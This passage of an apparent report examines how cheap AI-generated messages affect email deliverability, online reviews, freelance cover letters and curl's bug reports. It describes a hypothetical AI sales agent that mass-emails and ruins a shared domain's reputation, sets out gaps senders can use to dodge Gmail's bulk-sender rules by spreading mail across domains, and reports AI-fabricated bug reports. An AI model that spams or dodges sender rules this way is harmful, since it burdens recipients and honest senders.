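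That judgement is the sender's reputation. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describes four levels of reputation for domains and for IP addresses, the numbers that identify servers. Gmail rarely marks mail from senders with a high reputation as spam. Mail from a sender with a medium reputation has a fair chance of delivery unless the sender's spam increases noticeably. Mail from a sender with a low reputation will probably go to spam, and nearly all mail from a sender with a bad reputation goes to spam or is refused.

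An important part of the record is the complaint rate, which Google calculates daily, counting only messages that reach the inboxes of engaged recipients. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the penalty for exceeding the advised 0.1% grows with the rate. Bulk senders above 0.3% also lose access to Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. *Why AI SDRs Get Blocked*, an article by the sales-email vendor FirstSales about AI "sales development representatives", says that Google blocks a domain entirely at 0.3%, but Google's FAQ describes no such automatic block.

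The complaint rate can be misleading, because people complain only about messages they see. Once Gmail sends most of a domain's mail to the spam folder, the rate may drop to zero. A very low rate can mean either that recipients like the messages or that hardly anyone sees them.

Google permanently classifies a sender as a bulk sender once it has sent close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting mail from all of a domain's subdomains together. Bulk senders must include a one-click unsubscribe option in their marketing mail and honour requests within 48 hours, whereas American law allows 10 business days. In November 2025 Google began enforcing its requirements more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

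*Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*, a checklist for senders, lists the same DMARC requirement and 0.3% limit on complaints for Yahoo. According to FirstSales, Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft's Outlook all use machine learning to judge a sender's behaviour as well as its authentication.

Google's rules have two important gaps that sales agents can use. The rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to the Workspace accounts that many companies use, so they miss much business outreach. Other filters may still catch it. The bulk threshold also applies to each domain separately, so someone who sends 3,000 messages a day from each of 20 domains can send 60,000 without becoming a bulk sender. That sender avoids the stricter rules but must still follow the basic ones on authentication and complaints.

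### Ten agents on one domain

Suppose ten agents share a domain and each sends 10,000 messages a day, all of which reach personal Gmail inboxes. Nine agents choose their recipients carefully and draw complaints on 0.05% of their messages, or five each. The tenth writes to everyone it can find and draws complaints on 3%, or 300. The domain then has 345 complaints from 100,000 messages, a rate of 0.345%. That is above Google's limit, so all ten agents lose delivery, although nine of them are well below the stricter target of 0.1%.

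The nine careful agents can't get the domain below the limit by being more careful, because the tenth agent's 300 complaints would keep the domain's complaint rate at 0.3% even if nobody complained about the other nine's messages. They could get below the limit by sending a little over 18,000 extra messages with the same 0.05% complaint rate. Moving each agent to its own subdomain wouldn't help, because Google combines subdomains when it checks whether a domain complies.

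Removing the tenth agent would bring the rate down to 0.05% at once, though Google warns that filtering can take time to improve after complaints fall. The operator first has to find out which agent is responsible. Google lets senders label their campaigns and see the complaint rate for each label, so an operator who gives every agent its own label can identify the agent fairly easily.

The tenth agent has little reason of its own to stop. It gets credit for all the replies to its messages but bears only about a tenth of the loss in delivery. If the operator ranks agents by replies, the tenth may look like the best one until the domain's reputation collapses.

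Many small, unrelated firms use an email service that sends several customers' mail from one IP address, and Google warns that any one customer can affect the reputation of all of them. The service can protect the others by immediately removing any customer who sends spam, as Google advises.

Giving each agent a separate domain would confine the damage to the agent that caused it, but a firm can cheaply replace a ruined domain. FirstSales claims that teams sending large volumes of automated mail without proper preparation lose 10–20% of their sending domains each month, but it doesn't name the research behind this figure. It advises firms to spread their mail over several domains and to "warm up" each inbox, starting at 5 to 10 emails a day and taking about 45 days to reach even a moderate volume. Like the convention Friedman and Resnick described, this warm-up slows honest newcomers as well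 as spammers who keep changing domains.

### Honest mail in the spam folder

Filters also stop messages that people want, but nobody seems to know how often. Google acknowledges that it may mark some legitimate messages as spam. In an interview for *The surprising economics of spam* (Wood, 2012), Rao listed misfiled mail and deleting the spam that gets through as the two ways spam wastes people's time.

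In a 2025 benchmark by the firm Validity, about 84% of emails reached the inbox. Filters were probably right to keep out some of the rest, because the recipients would have called them spam. FirstSales therefore oversimplifies when it cites the benchmark to conclude that roughly one legitimate cold email in six never reaches the inbox. Measuring the filters' real error rate would require knowing what people would have thought of messages they never saw.

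Filtering mistakes probably affect some honest senders more than others. Gmail is less likely to mark a message as spam when the sender is in the recipient's contacts, and more likely to limit a sender with no history whose volume suddenly jumps. Both rules are sensible, but they favour people who already know each other and firms with a sending history. A student who writes to a researcher for the first time has neither advantage. Filters save readers a great deal of time, but they also make it harder for honest strangers to reach those readers.

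Recipients can recover a filtered message by marking it "not spam", but spammers have abused this too. Conversable Economist quotes Rao and Reiley's finding that, in four months of 2009 data from Yahoo Mail, 63% of "not spam" votes came from users who had never marked anything as spam. Many of those users were presumably spammers voting for their own mail. This was practical because new accounts were easy to open. In 2011 people and programs opened an average of 2.5 million Yahoo accounts a day, and Yahoo closed a quarter of them immediately and another quarter within a week.

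Email providers tried to block automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people can solve more easily than software can. As spammers' software improved, the puzzles became so hard that many legitimate users struggled with them. Spammers then hired people to solve them, and the advertised wage fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

### How much spam AI writes

Software can now write the messages as well as send them. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated how often spammers use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They examined emails that Barracuda's systems had detected as spam or attacks between February 2022 and April 2025. By the end of that period, AI had written at least 51% of the spam and about 14% of business email compromise, a type of fraud in which the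 attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or an LLM wrote a given email, so the researchers checked their detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so any that a detector labels as AI-written count as false positives. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the old emails and later flags half of the new ones, that error rate can't explain the increase.

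The method assumes that human writing has stayed much the same. If people have started to write more like chatbots, the detector will flag some of their emails too. The detector also can't easily distinguish emails an LLM wrote from emails it only polished. But a detector set to avoid false positives misses some AI-written text, so the researchers present their figures as minimums.

Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the AI-written share of spam rose continually from ChatGPT's release until early 2024. The purpose of the messages seems to have changed less than their style. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but were no more urgent in tone. Hao told Wang in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering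 Research Finds* (2025) that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing and have not changed their strategies.

Some of the spam emails were reworded versions of a single message. Barracuda's researchers think the senders were testing which wording got past filters and persuaded more people to click. Sending every recipient a different text also weakens an old defence, in which filters search other mail for the words and links in a message that many people have reported.

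The 51% figure is a share, so it doesn't show that AI has increased the amount of spam. Suppose spammers used to send 100 messages. If they now write 51 of those with AI, the total is still 100. If they still write 100 by hand and add 104 written with AI, the total rises to 204, and the AI share is again 51%. Barracuda's count for January 2026 doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't separate unwanted mail written with AI from the rest.

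### Why a falling reply rate doesn't stop senders

Sales firms' own data show how many people answer cold emails, but the numbers are hard to compare. Belkins' *What are B2B cold email response rates?* (2026) reports that the monthly reply rate fell from a peak of 0.54% in February 2025 to a low of 0.35% in December. The Next Web warns that AI may not be the cause and notes that Belkins changed its method. The firm now divides replies by all the emails it sent to new contacts, so the new figures can't be added to its earlier series.

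Another vendor's analysis, *I Analyzed 30.31 Million Cold Emails* (Patel, 2026), found an average reply rate of 4.5% for emails sent from July to October 2026, ten times Belkins's average for the year. The two firms have different customers and may count replies differently, so the gap doesn't mean that cold email recovered in 2026.

The differences within each data set are more useful. Patel found that campaigns with fewer than 200 prospects got nearly twice the replies of large ones, which suggests that careful targeting increases replies, although firms that run small campaigns may differ in other ways. In Belkins's data, companies with 11 to 50 employees replied to 0.49% of emails, compared with 0.22% for those with at least 10,000. Large companies may reply less because they receive more pitches, have stricter filters or take longer to make purchases. Patel also found that 57% of replies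 came from follow-up messages, so senders have a strong reason to write again to people who ignored the first email.

Tailored messages can get more responses per recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this on 7,700 people using phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link. Software searched the web for information about each person and wrote a message to match. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic emails written by either a person or an LLM, so the advantage came from the personal details, which cost very little to add. Sales emails may not benefit as much, and the effect could shrink once most messages in an inbox are personalised.

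Automation can benefit senders even when it lowers their reply rate. FirstSales claims that AI sales agents send about 6.4 times as many emails as manually managed campaigns and get reply rates about 38% lower. It cites an analysis of 1.5 million emails but doesn't say who did it, so the numbers are best treated as an illustration. If they are right, the agents get about four times as many replies (6.4 × 0.62 ≈ 4).

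For example, a manual campaign might send 1,000 emails and get 10 replies. The AI version would send 6,400 and get about 40. The extra 5,400 emails bring in about 30 more replies, and about 5,370 more people have to ignore or delete an email. The sender pays almost nothing for the extra emails because email has no postage. Some of the extra replies may be requests to stop writing, but a firm that counts every reply as a success will see a fourfold improvement.

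Complaint limits do little to change this, because they apply to the share of recipients who complain. If 0.08% of each campaign's recipients complain, both campaigns stay below Google's 0.1% target, although the larger one annoys more than six times as many people.

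## Online reviews: what fake ratings do to buyers and honest sellers

Most studies of fake reviews have to infer which reviews are fake. For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) observed sellers buying them by sending research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit people to post five-star reviews. Over nine months, they identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting, and tracked the products' ratings, prices and sales on Amazon before, during and after the recruitment.

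### How sellers buy five stars

On an average day in 2020 the researchers found about 23 of these groups. The average group had around 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but they soon came back. To avoid detection by Amazon, sellers gave willing members search terms instead of a link to the product. The member bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the price back through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid the reviewer a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, the review carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label.

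*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) puts the seller's cost for a bought review at the cost of making the product plus about a quarter of its price, which covers Amazon's commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee. For a $30 product that costs $10 to make, that is $17.50. The paper estimates that most sellers who bought reviews would earn back the cost of the first one within a few quarters. Only about half of the sellers who didn't buy reviews would have earned it back after two years. Many of them could therefore have profited but didn't buy reviews, perhaps out of conscience or fear of punishment.

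Most of the products were already established and fairly popular. Sellers recruited reviewers for only 94 of them during the product's first month on Amazon. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting for them, slightly above their competitors, though earlier unobserved campaigns may have raised that rating. Sellers tended to start buying fake reviews after several weeks of falling sales.

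Fake reviews helped sellers at first. A study by He and colleagues found that the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, though the gain began to fade after two weeks. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results.

These changes don't prove that the reviews raised sales, because many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect, the researchers used a sudden change in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around then and ended up with almost no extra reviews. The researchers compared them with the sellers of 1,307 products who had recruited at other times.

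Amazon ranks products by sales, so a lower number is better. The unlucky products, which went without their bought reviews, continued their earlier decline, and their ranks worsened by about 22%. The ranks of the products that had their bought reviews improved by about 16%. A product ranked 10,000th would therefore have slipped to about 12,200th without the reviews and climbed to about 8,400th with them.

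The comparison has weaknesses. The unlucky group is small, and its products were older and had more reviews, so the researchers matched similar products across the groups. The purge also fell in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, when people's shopping changed abruptly, but the analysis adjusts for changes that affected all products in a given week. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the gap between the groups disappeared. The study is fairly strong evidence that fake reviews increase sales, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

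### What happens when the buying stops

In theory, fake reviews could do little harm or even help buyers. The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that, under some conditions, sellers of good products buy more fake reviews than sellers of bad products do. A good new product with no reviews has trouble finding its first customers, and bought reviews could, like advertising, lead people to it who will like it.

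If that is what usually happens, ratings should stay high after sellers stop buying reviews, because satisfied customers will leave good reviews of their own. If sellers mainly use fake reviews to hide poor quality, ratings should fall as disappointed customers post bad ones.

The average weekly rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in the eight weeks after the last recruiting post, He and colleagues report, and sales fell too. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and it rose most for products less than 60 days old, where the advertising theory is most plausible. Two months after the buying stopped, more than 20% of these newer products' ratings were one star.

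The wording of the one-star reviews also changed. Before sellers bought fake reviews, the most distinctive words were about particular products, such as "duvet" and "milk frother". Afterwards they included "broke", "disappoint" and "waste money". Software could tell the earlier reviews from the later ones at least 61% of the time, so the difference is real, but the wording overlapped a lot.

This is good evidence against the idea that fake reviews typically go to good products that need a start, but it doesn't show that every product with fake reviews was bad. A product with 4.1 stars still pleases most of its reviewers, and an average can hide some products that deserved their early praise. Sellers also decide when to stop buying reviews, and some may have stopped because bad reviews were already arriving. Some customers may have given one star to correct a rating they thought was inflated.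 The researchers reasonably count that as harm too, since those customers had paid more than they would have with honest ratings or had passed over a better product.

Paying for reviews can work well when the payment doesn't depend on whether the review is favourable. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, buyers could earn rebates for informative reviews, positive or negative. Sellers with poor products have little reason to pay for honest reviews. Gandhi and colleagues cite a study in which high-quality sellers were the ones who chose to use the scheme, and the market worked better as a result.

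Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews of products in the Facebook sample, compared with 23% for competing products. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. So sellers had usually made the extra sales before Amazon deleted the reviews.

### Which sellers cheat, and whether rivals draw them in

Some businesses gain more from good reviews than others, and researchers have used this difference to work out which ones fake them. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Faking was much cheaper on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, than on Expedia, where only customers could. The paper argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains most from faking, because travellers already know roughly what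 to expect from a chain, and an owner with several chain hotels has more to lose from a scandal. A 2012 draft of the paper used half a million reviews of 3,082 hotels, according to PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews*.

Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels with a strong incentive to fake reviews had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, relative to other hotels. Their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, which suggests that some owners were also posting fake bad reviews of competitors. The comparison can't show which reviews were fake, but the result for neighbours is hard to explain without fake reviews. If TripAdvisor just attracted harsher critics, a hotel's reviews there should not depend on who owned the hotel next door.

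In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied the Boston restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants with weak reputations, meaning few reviews or recent bad ones, were more likely to have suspicious five-star reviews. Chains had fewer of these reviews. When a restaurant faced more competition from similar independent restaurants, it became more likely to receive suspicious negative reviews. These findings rely on Yelp's filter, which flags some genuine reviews and misses some fake ones.

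Together these studies suggest that pressure from rivals makes cheating more likely. Suspicious negative reviews increase with competition, suspicious positive reviews increase after a run of bad ones, and sales tend to fall before a seller recruits reviewers on Facebook. If a rival's fake reviews cause the bad ratings or lost sales, the victim has a reason to use fake reviews too. This response is plausible but unproven, since none of the studies documents an honest seller starting to cheat because a competitor did. It would help buyers little, because it would barely restore the information that five-star reviews used to provide.

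Attacks on rivals seem to be rare on Amazon. The attacker has to buy the competitor's product at full price, and some of the customers it drives away will go to other sellers. Sites that accept reviews from anyone, such as TripAdvisor in the hotel study, don't require a purchase, so an agent with many accounts could attack rivals there almost for free.

### What buyers and honest sellers lose

Fake reviews do two kinds of damage, which Gandhi and colleagues call misinformation and mistrust. Misinformation leads shoppers to buy worse products, and mistrust makes them discount all ratings, including honest ones. To measure the two separately, the researchers combined the data from the Facebook groups with a survey of what Amazon shoppers believe about fake reviews. They then modeled how people choose products and ran the model with and without each kind of damage, letting sellers adjust their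 prices.

The table shows the results as changes from a market with no fake reviews and full trust in ratings.

| | Shoppers' welfare | Honest sellers' profits | Cheating sellers' profits | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation only | −0.79% | −3.2% | +30% | +0.7% |
| Mistrust only | +0.15% | −1.7% | −3.5% | −1.7% |
| Both | −0.68% | −4.9% | +28% | −1.0% |

Counting both kinds of damage, the average shopper loses about 15 cents, although the draft's introduction gives 24. That is at most 1% of the price of a typical purchase. The loss is small partly because honest sellers cut their prices to compete with products that look better than they are, so their remaining customers pay less.

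In the second row, nobody cheats, but the suspicion that somebody might still costs honest sellers 1.7% of their profits. Shoppers gain slightly, because sellers who can't use ratings to show that their products are better have to compete on price. The model doesn't allow sellers to leave the market or new ones to enter, though. If lower profits drove out good products, shoppers could lose more than they gained from the price cuts.

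In the 2024 draft of the research, honest sellers lose more from misinformation than from mistrust. The 2025 version reverses this, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. The summary reports that honest sellers' unit sales fall by 4.4% while those of sellers using fake reviews rise by 27.2%, so the overall effect is similar in both versions.

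Shoppers in the survey had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were bad at telling which products had them, and reading the reviews didn't help. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a poor sign of cheating, so they penalised many good sellers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they also paid little attention to the number of reviews, although a large number is one of the best signs that a rating is credible.

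Amazon has mixed incentives to remove fake reviews. The text of the 2024 draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust* says that removing them would slightly reduce Amazon's revenue, but the figures in the table indicate the opposite, and the 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. In either case, quietly removing them would be a poor commercial strategy in the short run, because Amazon would lose the sales that misinformation brings in while shoppers remained suspicious. The table shows this as the move from the last row to the one above it.

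In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2022), 10,000 people in Britain were asked to shop on a site that looked like Amazon. Each person chose among five products at the same price, one better than the rest and one worse. Fake reviews led more people to choose lower-quality products, at an estimated loss of 12 cents per dollar spent. This is far more than the Amazon model's 1% because the experiment measures the effect on people who see fake reviews. The model averages over all shoppers, including those who would have bought the same thing anyway, and counts the benefit of lower prices.

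News stories and marketing often cite a far bigger number, $152 billion a year, as the cost of fake reviews. It comes from a 2021 estimate by the economist Roberto Cavazos and CHEQ, a company that sells protection against online fraud. They appear to have multiplied the $3.8 trillion of online spending that reviews supposedly influence by 4%, a share of fake reviews based on what review sites report about themselves.

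The $152 billion figure estimates how much spending fake reviews influence, not how much buyers lose. Somebody who buys a decent kettle partly because of a fake review has lost very little. The calculation also assumes that a fake review influences as much spending as a real one, and the 4% depends on how many fakes the sites catch and choose to report. If fake reviews did influence $152 billion of spending, and buyers lost 12 cents on each dollar as in the British experiment, the loss would be about $18 billion. That estimate isn't reliable either, but it shows how much treating every dollar as wasted can overstate the loss.

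### AI-written reviews and the suspicion they cause

Chatbots make it easy to write a convincing review of something the writer has never used. They also help real customers who struggle with spelling or don't enjoy writing, so an AI-written review isn't necessarily fake. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) examined how readers respond to AI-written reviews. They ran the AI detector ZeroGPT on about 79,000 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 125,000 Amazon reviews of camera, photo and video products.

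| | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged by mid-2023 | Flagged reviews likely to be false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurants | about 1.5% | about 2.3% | about two thirds |
| Amazon cameras | about 3% | about 6% | about half |

The last column treats the flags from before ChatGPT as the detector's mistakes, as Hao and colleagues did with spam. ZeroGPT's makers give a false-positive rate of 1% to 2%. When few reviews are AI-written, even that rate means a large share of the flags are mistakes.

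The data end in autumn 2023. Since AI wrote half of the spam in Barracuda's data by April 2025, the shares of reviews written by AI are probably much higher now too. In 2023, at least, the flagged reviews had about the same mix of star ratings as the others, so there was no sign of a flood of invented praise.

Readers found the flagged reviews less useful after ChatGPT's release. Compared with other reviews of similar length, star rating and tone, they received roughly 0.9 fewer "useful" votes on Yelp, where the average was 1.3, and about 4.6 fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, where the average was 6.5. Before the release, the same style of writing had made no difference to votes on Yelp and had earned extra votes on Amazon, so readers seem to have begun to doubt polished prose.

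To check whether bad reviewers were just more likely to use chatbots, Knight and colleagues followed nearly 5,000 Yelp reviewers from before the release to after it. Reviewers whose detected use of AI increased got fewer "useful" votes than they had on their earlier reviews. This drop occurred only among reviewers without Yelp's "Elite" badge, which the company awards for frequent, high-quality reviews. But in the simpler comparison of all reviews, Elite reviewers had the larger penalty for AI use, so the difference between the two groups depends on the method. The Amazon sample had too few repeat reviewers to give a clear answer.

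Votes can't show whether readers disliked the writing itself or the idea that a machine had written it. Researchers tried to separate the two explanations in three experiments whose designs they had registered in advance.

In the first, 292 people rated reviews on a seven-point scale. Some read real Yelp reviews and others read ChatGPT's rewrites, and the researchers told them that either a customer or ChatGPT had written the review. People who believed a customer was the author rated the rewrites about as highly as the originals. Labeling real customers' reviews as ChatGPT's lowered their ratings by 2.5 points for authenticity and 1.3 for helpfulness, which was more than the label lowered ratings of reviews ChatGPT had actually written.

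The second experiment, with 587 people, used only human-written reviews. A ChatGPT label lowered authenticity ratings by 1.3 points, and a label that said ChatGPT had only edited the customer's text lowered them by 0.7. The researchers also told half of the participants that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience", and for them the penalties largely disappeared. This suggests that people mainly worry that nobody had the experience described.

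The researchers had planned to exclude participants who didn't believe the verification, and that result leaves them out. With those people included, the ChatGPT label still lowered authenticity by 0.8 points and helpfulness by 0.4, so verification removed only about half of the penalty. The second set of numbers is a better guide to what a badge would achieve, because a platform's users will include people who doubt it.

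The experiment also tested a stronger promise than most shopping sites make. A "verified purchase" label shows that somebody bought the product, but it doesn't prove that their review is honest. The reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook had bought the products they reviewed. Among the reviews of those products, 98% of the ones Amazon later deleted had the label, compared with 96% of the ones it left up.

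In the third experiment, 286 people read unlabeled Yelp reviews and guessed how much of each one AI had written. They were only 7 percentage points more likely to suspect that AI had written most of a review when the detector had flagged it. They rated flagged reviews 0.9 points lower on authenticity when they had this suspicion, but rated the other flagged reviews no worse than the rest.

Readers penalise reviews they think are AI-written, and they are poor at telling which ones are. This is the most direct evidence that suspicion harms honest reviewers. A customer who writes carefully about a real meal may lose readers because other people have used chatbots to invent reviews. But the experiments measured what people thought of reviews, not what they bought, so they don't show how much the suspicion costs an honest restaurant.

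### When software reads the reviews

Many shoppers now see an AI summary before any reviews. Amazon introduced its version in August 2023. The system identifies topics that many reviews mention, such as battery life, and classifies the comments on each as positive or negative. A language model then turns the results into a short paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the common topics don't affect the summary.

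According to Zhai and Ching's *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (2026), this design favours fake reviews. People who invent praise tend to repeat the same general merits, while real customers describe varied, specific experiences. Fake reviews are also longer and more positive, so they are more likely to mention a common topic and to praise it. The summary gives extra weight to similar reviews, whereas a star average counts each review once.

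Zhai and Ching found that products likely to have fake reviews got more positive summaries than other products with similar ratings. The difference disappeared among expensive products, for which each fake review costs sellers more. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of suspect products improved by around 20%, while the ranks of products Amazon sells itself worsened by around 10%. The evidence on sales is weaker than the evidence on the summaries, because the two groups of products differ in other ways and something else may have affected them when the summaries were introduced. The study also identifies suspect products partly by a website's credibility grades.

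Zhai and Ching point out that a more accurate version of the same software would make the bias worse, because it would find the common topics more reliably.

The study bears only indirectly on AI agents that choose and buy products for people. An agent that relies on Amazon's summary or star ratings would inherit their errors, and it might repeat the same mistake for thousands of buyers. An agent that reads every review might do no better, since people in the Amazon survey who read the reviews were no better at spotting fakes. A more promising test looks at who wrote the reviews. It was 93% accurate, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but it needs data on reviewers' other activity, which an agent looking at a single product page doesn't have.

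## Job applications, bug reports and posts: platform records of cheap messages in bulk

Cover letters have lost value as evidence in much the same way as reviews. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, the average coding job received 29 applications before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. Employers filled about the same share of jobs as before, so an application's chance of success fell by 55%. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the platform's internal records to test whether employers can still learn anything from a tailored letter. Under Spence's theory, a letter should be informative only while it takes effort to write.

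### Cover letters before and after AI

The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. To measure how well a proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade it on nine questions. Five, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post. The other four covered general qualities such as experience and clear English. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. Scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

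Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $25.67 less. By spring 2024, it helped only as much as bidding $14.85 less. This comparison understates the drop because scores had become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. On the same estimates, one extra point was worth about $9.20 before ChatGPT and $3.30 in 2024.

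Employers had good reason to care less about the score. In the earlier period, hired workers were 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating for each extra point their proposal scored. By 2024 the score no longer predicted this. The time a worker spent on an application still did, but employers can't see it. They could once infer it from the proposal, because workers who took longer wrote more tailored ones. But among proposals written with an AI tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023, those that took longer scored lower.

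Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool using 5.8 million applications for web-programming and marketing jobs. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. Workers wrote only about 17% of letters with the tool, but letters written without it lost value too. Some of those probably came from ChatGPT, and employers couldn't tell which. Other applicants' use of AI therefore reduced the benefit of writing each letter by hand. Workers with access to the tool may have gained a little, as their callbacks rose by about 5%, but that result is fragile.

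### Who gains and who loses

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up hiring worse workers, and other things changed after 2022. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Workers differ in ability and in their cost of doing the job, and each chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort comes more easily to able workers, so their proposals are better on average. Employers weigh the price, the proposal and visible facts such as the worker's reputation on the site. The researchers estimated abilities and costs from real bids, effort and hiring decisions, then ran the model without the proposals.

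| Outcome | Change without informative proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

Without a proposal to show their ability, able workers have to compete on price. They lose partly because they tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost are hit hardest, with employers hiring them 24% less often. Overall, the change barely affects employers, since lower prices make up for worse work.

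The model assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, but proposals were still somewhat informative in 2024. It also gives employers no new way to screen applicants, such as a short paid test. On the other hand, it leaves out the extra applications. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages in the five months after the AI tool's launch. This is compatible with the model, in which the main change is who gets the work.

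The average time spent on an application fell from 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT to 1.08 minutes in 2024. But because each job drew more than twice as many applications, applicants' combined time per job rose from about 43 minutes to 68, if the measured times are typical. Employers looked at about 12 applications per job before and 17 after, and the number they ignored rose from 17 to 46.

### Bug reports: from junk to a flood of real findings

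Software projects that accept reports from strangers can, in principle, check them. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. It used to pay people who found security vulnerabilities, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN, a free-software news site.

In September 2025 the curl project was receiving three or four security reports a week, and a team of seven assessed them, according to lead developer Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Most did not describe a real security problem, and a growing number were made up by AI. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include an example that cites a function that doesn't exist and gives made-up debugging output for a crash that never happened.

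The maintainers first tried to stop the junk reports without ending the bounty. They asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. They banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project stopped paying bounties on February 1.

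Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk had almost disappeared by spring. The team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, while reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. The end of the bounty probably put off some people who were guessing for money, but it can't be the whole explanation, because developers on many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. AI tools were also improving at the time.

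Better reports increased the maintainers' workload, because an obvious fake is quick to dismiss but a detailed, plausible report can take hours or days to assess. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week October 24, 2026* that about ten reports arrived each day for several days that month. According to his *ignore the slop* (2026), all of the hundreds of reports in the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate but far too long.

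The slides quote an estimate by the security firm Contrast Security that compares the cost of generating findings with the cost of reviewing them. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. The firm sells security products and has an interest in the problem looking large. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

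A batch of reports in November shows what the current ones are like. The maintainers had signed up for a free scanning service from the AI company Anthropic, which sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

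The last of these had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The other verdicts partly reflect the project's recent decision to raise its bar for calling something a vulnerability. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing, and 11 of those had not been fixed two weeks later. Many were faults no user had ever run into. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

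This is close to the congestion model, since most of these reports would be welcome if they arrived one at a time. Ignoring them would leave users exposed to the few flaws that matter, so the maintainers have rationed their attention in other ways. Since October 26 they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts in his announcement, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The project also limits each contributor to two open code submissions at a time, whether or not they use AI.

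Honest bug reporters can no longer earn a reward or have lesser flaws reviewed privately. Nobody has published a count of those who gave up reporting.

### How little the records say about agents

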